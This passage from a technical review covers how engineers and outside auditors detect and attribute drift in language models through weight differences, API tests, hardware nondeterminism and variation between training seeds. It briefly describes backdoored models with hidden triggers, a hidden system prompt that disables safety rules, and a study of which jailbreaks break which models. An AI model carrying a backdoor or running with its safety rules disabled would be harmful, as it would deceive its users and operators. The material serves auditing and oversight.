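ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each part responds to an input pattern vᵢ by adding activation in the direction uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The strongest parts should correspond to the main things the model learned. To interpret them, the researchers looked for prompts that produced strong activation along uᵢ. In the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, they found signs of training on maths, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's training data is public, so they could check their findings for that model against it.

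A weight difference can also reveal what text a model saw without showing that its behaviour changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. They also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. Their method for finding triggers in the weights ranked the trigger just as highly in a control model as in a backdoored one. If the support assistant's engineers found signs of refund complaints in a weight difference, they would still have to test whether the assistant now answered such complaints differently.

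Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model name the topic of its own fine-tuning. They trained it on 4,660 fine-tunes with known topics, each hidden behind a secret trigger. On 100 unseen fine-tunes, the models' answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on the model's replies to 20 ordinary questions. But an adapter trained to name hidden topics was essentially useless for summarising news stories that other models had learned. The approach would therefore help little if engineers didn't already know what kind of change to expect.

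### Fine-tuning, quantization or a new system prompt?

All of these methods compare two versions of a model, but most of the studies knew in advance that fine-tuning had caused the difference. An engineer investigating drift may not know this. Raju's figures suggest that the size of a change is not enough to identify its cause. In the appendix, 4-bit quantization produced a drift of 6.2%, and a change to the weights in adapter form, at one common size, produced 6.4%. (Raju specifies only the size and starting scale of these adapters, so they were probably random changes rather than trained ones.)

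The structure of the weight difference, ΔW, might better separate fine-tuning from quantization. A rank-16 adapter can change a weight matrix in at most 16 independent directions, so ΔW has at most 16 non-zero singular values (σ). Quantization rounds almost every weight by a small amount, which should spread the change over many directions unrelated to any particular topic. Fine-tuning all the weights could be harder to distinguish from quantization because it also changes them in many directions. None of these papers tests whether the pattern of σ, or any other signature, can separate the two.

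A new system prompt doesn't change the weights, so ΔW is zero and the hashes match, but its effect on the activations could look very much like that of fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues derive their trait directions from contrasting system prompts, so a new instruction to refuse harmful requests would probably move the assistant's activations along the harmlessness direction, just as safety training might. None of these papers tests this either.

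Engineers who have kept both the old and new weights can tell fine-tuning, quantization and prompt changes apart by replaying the same inputs through both models. A characteristic pattern in the activations is therefore most useful when the old weights are gone and only stored activations remain. To test whether such a pattern can identify the cause in that situation, researchers would have to fine-tune, quantize and re-prompt copies of the same model until all three had drifted equally far. They would then have to check whether a method developed on some models could correctly label the changes in others.

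## Can someone with only API access tell that a model has changed?

People with only access to a model's API, the interface through which other software uses it, can often detect that the model has changed, sometimes for less than a dollar a year, but they can rarely tell what changed. If the support assistant's company rented its model from a provider instead of running it, its engineers could only send requests to the API and study the replies. They could not hash the model's weights or probe its activations. Most outside researchers are in the same position.

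An outsider chooses the inputs and the instrument, so D and E can stay constant. Any lasting difference in the replies must then come from the provider's weights or pipeline. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that an *endpoint*, the address at which a provider serves a model, gives answer y to prompt x. The outsider tests two hypotheses:

- H₀: Q(y | x) is the same in January and June for every prompt x.
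- H₁: Q(y | x) differs for at least one prompt.

A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a real difference. H₀ is about the answers, not the weights, so rejecting it shows only that the service behaves differently. The outsider also needs answers saved in January, unless January's version is still available.

### With a copy of the weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and compare the API with the genuine version. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this in three steps.

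1. Send 100 ordinary user questions to the API, once each, and run each question 100 times on the local copy.
2. Score every answer by how unexpected its words are. At each token, the local model ranks its whole vocabulary from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer.
3. Find the position r of the API's answer among the 100 local answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

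If both run the same model, the API's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere, so the positions spread evenly. If the API's model tended to choose less likely words, they would bunch near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread,

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [ (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ ]²,

where n is the number of questions and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest position.

The researchers simulated a provider that sends some requests to a substitute model. They varied the share of requests sent to the substitute from none to all, and averaged the test's power over those shares. Because the test has a 5% false alarm rate, a test no better than chance at detecting the substitute would score about 0.05.

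| Substitute | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit version | 0.642 | 0.586 | 0.392 |
| 8-bit version | 0.132 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Hidden system prompt that disables safety rules | not tested | 0.892–0.895 | 0.858–0.893 |

The test did no better than chance at detecting the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma, and the other two tests in the study weren't reliable either. The Llama result was only slightly better. A provider could therefore switch to 8-bit weights without this test detecting it, though a drastic new system prompt would be easy to detect.

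### With log probabilities

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the text. These are the only internal statistics most outsiders can get. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, return log probabilities.

Their method, log-probability tracking, sends "x" ten times at each date and requests one token of output. It averages each token's log probability at each date, giving āᵢ(1) and āᵢ(2), and calculates

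S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ(1) − āᵢ(2)|

over the n tokens that appear in the replies. Shuffling the 20 replies between the two dates, as in the test for embedded messages, shows how large S gets by chance.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers built a benchmark, TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning the model for 1 to 512 steps, deleting weights or adding random noise to the weights. They used it on five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of changed from unchanged models. Checking accuracy on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. At GPT-4.1's prices, however, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

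The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but only when the step updates all the weights. Fine-tuning with adapters was hard for every method to detect. In the smallest model, one adapter step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one full step did, and it took 256 adapter steps to move them as far as a single full step.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. However, the monitor compared each day's replies with the previous day's, and this rolling baseline can miss slow drift.

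### With text alone

Most endpoints return only text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both the API and a reference, which can be the original weights or the same API at an earlier date. They compare the two sets with maximum mean discrepancy, the statistic that can also detect changes in embedded messages. Here, the similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token:

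k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = y′ᵢ].

If answers within each set match one another more often than they match answers in the other set, the two sources probably differ. In simulations, this test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text.

The researchers then audited 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights, so ordinary rounding to 16 bits is unlikely to explain the differences. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. (Liang co-founded Together AI.)

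Other studies found the test much weaker. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports power below 0.2 for detecting an 8-bit version of the smaller model it tested. Zhu and colleagues obtained power between 0.043 and 0.158 for their 8-bit models, but they used 100 answers instead of 250, used shorter answers and averaged over partial substitution. A power figure applies only to the set-up in which it was measured, so customers should measure power for the change that matters to them.

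The test is also expensive to repeat, at $146 a year for hourly checks, and it scored only 0.670 on TinyChange. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reduced the cost by choosing prompts that are unusually sensitive to change. For these prompts, called *border inputs*, two tokens tie as the most likely start of the answer.

Their sensitivity comes from the *temperature* T, a setting that divides the raw scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. If the scores of two leading tokens differ by Δ, the first has probability

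p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T)).

At a tie, Δ is zero and each token appears half the time. Suppose a tiny fine-tune raises one token's score by 0.01. At T = 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a huge number of requests to detect. At T = 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the other token almost never appears. If one token had already been ahead by 1.0, the API would return that token every time at this temperature, both before and after the fine-tune. Low temperature therefore makes border inputs extremely sensitive to small changes in the model, but makes almost all other prompts useless for detecting them.

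Exact ties should almost never occur, but computers round numbers, and small fluctuations in live systems decide between nearly equal scores. To find border inputs, the researchers send short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that give more than one answer. For most of the commercial APIs they tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Each later check sends five border inputs three times each. An unchanged tie gives the same token all three times in a quarter of cases, so a constant answer to one prompt is weak evidence of a change, but five independent ties would all do this in only about one check in a thousand.

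| Method | Needs from the API | Requests per check | TinyChange score | Hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | Text | 15 | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model equality testing | Text | 250 | 0.670 | $146 |

The border-input score comes from a later version of the benchmark, with nine models and some smaller changes, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two. On that version, log-probability tracking still did slightly better than border inputs. Border inputs scored 0.87 for a single step of full fine-tuning.

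The researchers searched for border inputs at 131 live endpoints and found them at up to 78%. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One of these occurred because the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter model on 29 January, according to its public changelog.

### Repeating a behavioural test

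The tests above can show that a model changed, but not whether the change matters to users. Repeating an ordinary evaluation can show that, though the results are noisier. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) compared two sets of conversations with ChatGPT-5 under the API name "gpt-5-chat-latest", one from mid-August 2025 and one from early October. In both, another language model played a trusting user with signs of mania, conspiracy theories or similar ideas. The conversations started from the same 14 opening messages and continued for 20 turns. GPT-5 then graded the replies for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as suggesting professional help.

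ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August, and roughly the reverse in October. The results for GPT-4o hardly changed between the same dates, so a change in the simulated user or the grader is an unlikely explanation. The size of the reversal is less certain, because human graders found only about 2.6 times as much helpful as harmful behaviour in the October conversations.

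Kaplan notes that this study, like other outside comparisons such as the 2023 study of ChatGPT by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, doesn't state how small a change it could have detected. Comparing only two dates also can't show whether a change was gradual. OpenAI says "gpt-5-chat-latest" points to the version ChatGPT currently uses, so a new version is a plausible cause, but a new system prompt or safety filter could have had the same effect.

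More frequent measurements help show when a model changed. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to rate the same policies twice a day for 30 days in autumn 2026. The second run immediately repeated the first as a null test. Daily values from Mistral's chatbot showed a single step on 27 September, when Mistral moved the account to a new interface. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.05 to 2.92 and stayed low. Without the daily values, the change could have looked like slow drift, because the ratings differed more the further apart in time they were.

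Vasilyev found two other changes. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training data and wrote comments that were about 16% longer. This suggests that Anthropic served another model or configuration under the same name, although a model's statements about itself are weak evidence. On five days, Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral ratings at both effort settings. Vasilyev could not find the cause, but the effort setting is an unlikely one, and Anthropic's published system prompt had not changed.

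### Different causes of the same alarm

In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor by deliberately changing the endpoint it monitored. The monitor sends 800 short requests, turns the answers into embeddings and compares them with a fixed baseline until it detects a change. It raised the same alarm for a new model, a new version, 8-bit weights and different serving software, each time at the first check after the change. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

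Together with the other studies, this gives a long list of possible causes for one alarm.

| What changed | Example of an alarm |
|---|---|
| Weights | One step of full fine-tuning, detected by log probabilities |
| Quantization | 8-bit weights, detected by Leshin and colleagues |
| System prompt | Hidden instructions, detected by the rank-based test |
| Routing | Together AI's redirect to a larger model |
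| Serving software | A switch from one inference program to another |
| Hardware | A replacement for a failed machine at the provider Parasail |
| Text formatting | A missing space at the start of each answer |

Zhu and colleagues applied Gao and colleagues' test to a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face. The missing space shifted every character by one position, so the test detected a difference every time. When the researchers restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%.

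The size of a measured difference doesn't reveal its cause either. Gao and colleagues found that Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the original's, which a different sampling setting might also explain. *Token Arena* (2026) compares each host's output probabilities with those of the developer's own API on 1,024 prompts. It labels large differences "quantized or modified", but the score measures only distance, so it can't show that quantization is responsible.

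Sometimes the form of a change helps identify its cause. At one endpoint, Chauvin and colleagues saw the returned tokens change while their probabilities stayed the same. This points to a change in the software that converts tokens into text. Retraining is very unlikely to have caused it.

### Comparing hosts, snapshots and candidate models

Outsiders can rule out some causes by monitoring several endpoints at once. If an open-weight model changes at one host but not at others, that host's copy or serving system is the likely source. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor detected a change in Kimi-K2 at nearly every check of the host DeepInfra, but no change at Moonshot, which made the model. If all hosts appeared to change on the same day, the monitor's own code would be the first thing to check.

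Comparing an alias with a dated snapshot is useful for a closed model. If the alias's outputs change and the snapshot's don't, the provider has probably pointed the alias at a new version. If both change together, the cause is more likely something they share, such as serving software or hardware. The support assistant's company could compare them by sending the same test prompts to both names.

However, a snapshot's name does not fix the whole system. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) examined a code that OpenAI returned with each answer to identify the configuration behind it. Over two months, they sent 11,600 identical requests to each of six model names. Even the dated snapshots each returned between 37 and 163 different codes. The "gpt-4o" alias shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other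 two GPT-4o snapshots, which helped show where the alias pointed. But with so many codes in use, a new one is poor evidence that the model's behaviour has changed, and OpenAI now lists the field containing the code as deprecated.

An outsider can also compare the endpoint with a list of candidate models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) send a model 250 requests spread over five questions, each asking it to pick from a few letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the pattern of choices helps to identify them. An audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048. If a share π of requests goes to another model, as in a staged rollout, the observed pattern is a weighted average of the two models' patterns. The method finds the candidate model and the value of π that make the observed choices most probable. Weekly audits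 might show that what looked like smooth drift was really a rollout, though the researchers tested their estimates only in simulations with a constant share.

The method can only choose among the models on its list. If the provider had changed the system prompt instead of the model, the answers might resemble another model's, and the method would identify the wrong cause. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the test for a difference cannot by itself distinguish a substitute model from added retrieval, tools or other changes to the serving system.

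Confirmation usually has to come from the provider. Parasail told Leshin and colleagues that one of its machines had failed. But when Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

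## How much do readings vary with hardware, serving software and training runs?

Moving a model to different hardware or serving software can change its activations even if its weights stay the same. Training twice on the same data also produces two somewhat different models. Engineers need to know how large both effects are before they attribute drift to users or new training data.

### Why identical inputs give different numbers

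Most language models run in 16-bit number formats such as BF16. Between 1 and 2, BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, and the computer rounds every result to the nearest BF16 number, so the order of addition can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first and then 1 gives 1.0078, while adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1.

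- If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- If it adds 1 to the first number, it gets 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result. A language model adds up thousands of products for each activation, and a GPU splits these sums into parts that it computes in parallel. Several things affect how the GPU splits them.

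- **Batch size.** With few requests in a batch, the GPU often splits each sum more finely to keep all its cores busy.
- **Kernel.** A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU. Software libraries contain many kernels for multiplying matrices, and each may add in a different order.
- **Number of GPUs.** When several GPUs share a matrix, each adds up its own part. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) identifies this as a separate source of variation.
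- **Chip type.** Libraries choose different kernels on different chips. The matrix units in successive Nvidia generations also round intermediate results differently, in ways that Nvidia does not document, according to Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that when a model answers requests, the variation comes mainly from changes in batch size, which change the order of addition. A user can't control the batch size because it depends on how many other people send requests at the same moment. The common explanation, a race between GPU cores in which the order of addition depends on which core finishes first, is mostly wrong in this setting. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same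 result every time, and a whole batch of requests is repeatable too.

### From a rounding difference to a different answer

In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) traced rounding differences through the 22 layers of TinyLlama. They ran the same prompts in BF16 and in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps, and always took the most likely token (temperature zero). Each layer added some rounding error and passed it on. The last matrix multiplication, which turns activations into raw token scores, enlarged the difference about fivefold, leaving a typical score 0.026 apart between the two formats.

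A difference of that size usually has no effect on the text. If the leading token has score z₁ and another token has score z₂, the second overtakes the first only if

δ₂ − δ₁ > z₁ − z₂,

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes that rounding makes to the two scores. On 100 maths problems, 59 answers differed between the formats. In 30 of them, the top two scores were within 0.001 of each other at the first changed token, and usually exactly tied. In the other 29, the gap was larger, and Du and colleagues blame errors that had built up earlier.

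Once one token changes, the model continues from a different text. When Thinking Machines sent a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, all the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After 1,000 tokens, there were 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

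*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when comparing answers generated alone with those generated in changing batches. Hundreds of tokens often matched before the first difference, but after it, most answers shared almost no further run of tokens. An internal statistic computed over stored text avoids this problem because every run processes the same tokens.

### How much answers and probabilities vary

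Yuan and colleagues measured the benchmark accuracy of four models at temperature zero under 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the configurations, in percentage points.

| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
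| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The largest figure, which the paper's summary describes as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", applies to one model on the 30 problems of the AIME mathematics contest. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the variation amounts to fewer than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. The two DeepSeek models reason at length before they answer, which gives a rounding difference more chances to change a token. On AIME, the length of their answers to the same question typically varied by more than 9,000 tokens.

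An average can stay stable while individual answers change. When Du and colleagues switched Qwen2.5-3B from BF16 to FP16, 19 of 100 maths answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but accuracy moved only from 27% to 28%. With Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66% of the problems, only two answers changed in this way.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities, which are closer to an internal statistic. They ran each test prompt 50 times alongside other randomly chosen prompts, using four models, three types of Nvidia GPU and a Huawei chip. For about 90% of the probabilities, the highest and lowest values in 50 runs were less than 0.01 percentage points apart. For about 1%, the gap reached 5 percentage points.

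The large variations occurred at probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. Raw scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but softmax turns a small change Δz in one score into a probability change of about

Δp ≈ p(1 − p) Δz.

Du and colleagues' typical difference of 0.026 changes a probability of 0.5 by 0.0065 and a probability of 0.99 by only 0.0003. A team that tracks one token's probability should therefore expect more noise when the model is undecided about that token. The variation was about the same size across chips and models, including Gemma models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

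The two studies found opposite effects of batch size, but they measured different things. Fu and colleagues changed the other prompts in a batch while keeping its size constant, and found more variation in larger batches. Yuan and colleagues compared probabilities across hardware configurations and found more variation in smaller batches. Neither result is a safe basis for correcting a reading, so it is better to measure the noise on the system in question.

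### Making inference repeatable

A *batch-invariant* kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines' answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. On a smaller Qwen model, generating 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation. Gond and colleagues measured a larger slowdown in the serving program SGLang. With 11 requests in progress, it generated 931 tokens per second normally and about 415 in deterministic mode, even if only one request needed a repeatable answer.

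Their own system, LLM-42, slows down only the requests that need repeatability.

1. It generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels.
2. It periodically reprocesses the latest tokens in a batch of fixed size, which fixes the order of addition.
3. If the two passes agree, it releases the tokens to the user. If they don't, it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there.

More than half of the requests finished without going back. The guarantee covers tokens, but activations in the fast pass can still vary, so a probe on such a system should use activations from the second pass.

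Neither method makes different chips produce the same results. Doing all the arithmetic in FP32 makes changed tokens rare on any hardware, but it doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 for each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between configurations. The chips still add numbers in different orders, but the remaining differences are usually too small to change a token.

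ReproFuse, by Cooper and colleagues, fixes the order in which numbers are added. It splits each sum according to the shape of the matrices alone and avoids the undocumented matrix units. Its results were identical to the last bit on three generations of Nvidia GPU (A100, L40S and H100) in all seven test cases, whereas LayerCast's never matched on all three. ReproFuse also ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. The guarantee covers the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, but the results of other parts, including attention, may still differ between chips.

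A monitoring team may not need any of these systems. It can run the fixed probe set separately from live traffic, with the same batches, software and chip type each time, without changing the live service. Du and colleagues got identical outputs from repeated runs of this kind as long as the number format stayed the same. The prompts must be identical too, but the standard chat template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, runs on different GPUs that spanned two calendar days gave different answers to as many as 37.6% of prompts. The differences looked like a hardware effect, but none would have occurred if the date in the prompts had stayed the same.

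Software updates can also make results less repeatable. In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) examined published GPU kernels written by AI agents and found that 19 of the 83 they could test gave results that depended on the batch. A serving team that adopts such a kernel for speed may add variation that ordinary correctness tests miss because they allow small errors.

### Noise and systematic offsets

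If rounding pushes each prompt's score up or down at random, with standard deviation σ, the error in a mean over n independent scores is about σ/√n. A systematic offset b does not shrink in this way. The expected squared error of the mean is

σ²/n + b²,

and collecting more data reduces only the first term.

Averaging over many sampled answers removes much of the random variation. Yuan and colleagues let the DeepSeek Qwen model choose tokens at random and measured its accuracy on AIME problems in BF16 under six configurations. The standard deviation across configurations was 1.7 points with 16 attempts per problem and 0.4 with 64. They attribute this variation largely to limited precision, but with 64 attempts the standard deviation in FP32 was higher, at 0.7, so the remaining variation was probably ordinary sampling noise.

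There is good evidence that different systems also have repeatable offsets on individual prompts. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) asked one Qwen model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "Yes" was 0.38, 0.50 or 0.56, depending on the combination of serving program, attention software and GPU. These probabilities correspond to gaps of −0.50, 0 and +0.25 between the "Yes" and "No" scores. Adjacent BF16 numbers between 32 and 64 are 0.25 apart, so one or two rounding steps in the final scores could explain the whole difference.

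The researchers then trained a classifier to recognise 30 such combinations from text answers alone. At temperature zero, 113 prompts were enough for it to identify the serving program, the attention software and the GPU type every time, so the differences cannot be pure noise. At a temperature of 0.9, it still identified the GPU type 58% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

The fingerprints don't show that the mean score will move, because one prompt's score may rise on a new chip while another's falls. Suppose the offsets for individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.05 and average zero over all possible prompts. The mean of a fixed set of 100 probe prompts will then typically shift by about 0.05/√100 = 0.005. Repeating the same 100 prompts doesn't reduce this shift, but using 10,000 prompts reduces it to about 0.0005. If the offsets don't average zero, a larger set won't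 remove the average offset. Khatri found no consistent direction in the effect of batch size, but a new chip or number format would need its own test.

Suppose that new chips raise the support assistant's mean score by 0.005, the effect that the crossed replay attributed to the pipeline. From February to June, the company moves another fifth of its servers to the new chips each month. If the engineers spread a large fixed probe set across the fleet, the reading rises by 0.001 a month, even though the weights and inputs stay the same. A staged rollout of a new version would also produce a straight-line rise. Monthly samples of live requests, with a standard error of 0.010, would be too noisy to show the trend. But a repeated run of the fixed set might have a standard error of only 0.0005, so the rise would exceed the 95% threshold of 0.0014 in March. Removing the sampling noise makes the hardware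 trend easier to detect, but engineers could then mistake it for a change in the model.

If the evaluation always runs on one machine, the reading instead stays flat until someone replaces that machine, then jumps by 0.005. In either case, the engineers can measure the offset by running the probe set on both chip types in the same week, then subtract it from later readings. They should repeat the measurement after a software update, because the offset depends on the combination of chip and software. None of the studies here followed a mean reading through a fleet migration, so it is not known how often such trends occur in practice.

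### How far two trainings on the same data differ

Training is much more sensitive than inference, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. A *random seed* normally sets the initial weights and the order of the data, but rounding adds variation even when the seed stays the same. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), a study of models with one-bit weights, reports that reruns of one seeded configuration differed in loss by up to about 0.02 nats, which is a change of about 2% in the probability that a model typically gives the correct next token.

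Researchers have known for years that fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, gives different results with different random seeds. More recent work shows that the size of the effect depends strongly on what is measured. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between models of 1.3 billion parameters, even when only the initial weights differed, although one common benchmark was fairly stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training on artificial sequences first improves a language model. Across three seeds, average benchmark scores varied by 0.5 points and scores on a grammar test by 1.6. The estimated effect of the artificial sequences on the grammar score ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, so a researcher comparing a single pair of models could have found either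 harm or benefit.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examines whether models fail on the same jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Pairs of training runs that shared their initial weights, or their data order, were no more alike than pairs that shared neither, so neither part of the seed seems to be responsible alone.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared next-token probabilities in public checkpoints of Pythia models, using five seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply as they began to use context, even though all of them were still improving. Larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest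 ended about as far apart as they had started. The models agreed most on common words and on function words such as "the". On rare words, they disagreed more at the end of training than at the beginning. A drift statistic based on common words would therefore vary less between training runs.

### Similar losses, different representations

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how models from different training runs differ internally. Yang and Park trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seed. They trained them on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, with each city named only by a code. A model could learn from these statements where the cities are, and its activations could then represent something like a map.

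The researchers fine-tuned every model to calculate angles between lines connecting cities. The four cities in each training example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test mixed the two groups. The models' losses before fine-tuning were within 5% of one another, yet accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Most models, including many that failed the mixed test, did well on new examples of the kind used in fine-tuning. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than changing the original training seed.

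Yang and Park tested whether the representations caused the difference by training two poor models to imitate the activations of one of the best. After fine-tuning, the poor models reached 28% and 27% on the mixed test. When they imitated the good model's *outputs* instead, they matched its predictions more closely but stayed at about 7%. Models that behave almost identically can therefore have internal differences that affect how well they perform after fine-tuning. The main experiments used tiny models and an artificial world, but imitating activations also improved a weak version of Pythia with 160 million parameters, from 26% to 40% on two-step reasoning questions.

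*Logic Before Language* (2026) uses CKA to measure how similar each layer of a model is to every other layer, and finds that the resulting patterns correlate above 0.99 across three seeds. This is compatible with the previous result, because two models can have the same relationships between their layers and still arrange particular inputs differently within each layer.

A linear probe trained on one model may be useless on another, because separately trained models need not represent a property along the same direction. The support assistant's engineers can compare probe scores directly only between fine-tunes of the same base model, and even these scores vary with the seed, as Kaplan's did.

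### Repeatable training

Developers can remove this variation at a price. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish *determinism*, which means getting the same result every time on the same machine, from *reproducibility*, which means getting the same bits on different hardware. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can check each training step on a consumer GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer. This required three main changes:

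- every sum has a fixed order, including sums across machines;
- the training data form a single sequence that doesn't depend on the number of GPUs;
- each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, so it doesn't matter which GPU computes it.

Training took about five times as long as with standard software. Determinism on one type of machine slows training less. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic attention, one of the main obstacles, reduces speed by up to 37.9%, and describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry.

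Repeatable training helps to find faults. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, describes a system at ByteDance that compares two training runs operation by operation and finds the first result that differs by even one bit. Because the system controls harmless variation, the first mismatch is strong evidence of an error. The system has diagnosed more than twenty problems in production, including silently corrupted data. Open-1B's checks could also show whether a developer used undeclared training data, because repeating the affected step with the declared data would give different weights.

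However, making training repeatable doesn't make the model less sensitive to small changes. If rounding errors alone can make two runs diverge, replacing a few documents can too, whatever those documents contain. A developer who repeats a run exactly, apart from the new data, therefore measures the effect of the data's content combined with an accidental effect of disturbing the run.

### Judging a suspected change in training data

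The way to separate the two is to train several times on the *old* data with different seeds. In the crossed replay, June's weights raised the support assistant's score on January's requests from 0.200 to 0.220. Suppose the developer suspects new fine-tuning data and repeats January's fine-tune five times from the same base model, with these results:

0.198, 0.205, 0.192, 0.208, 0.197.

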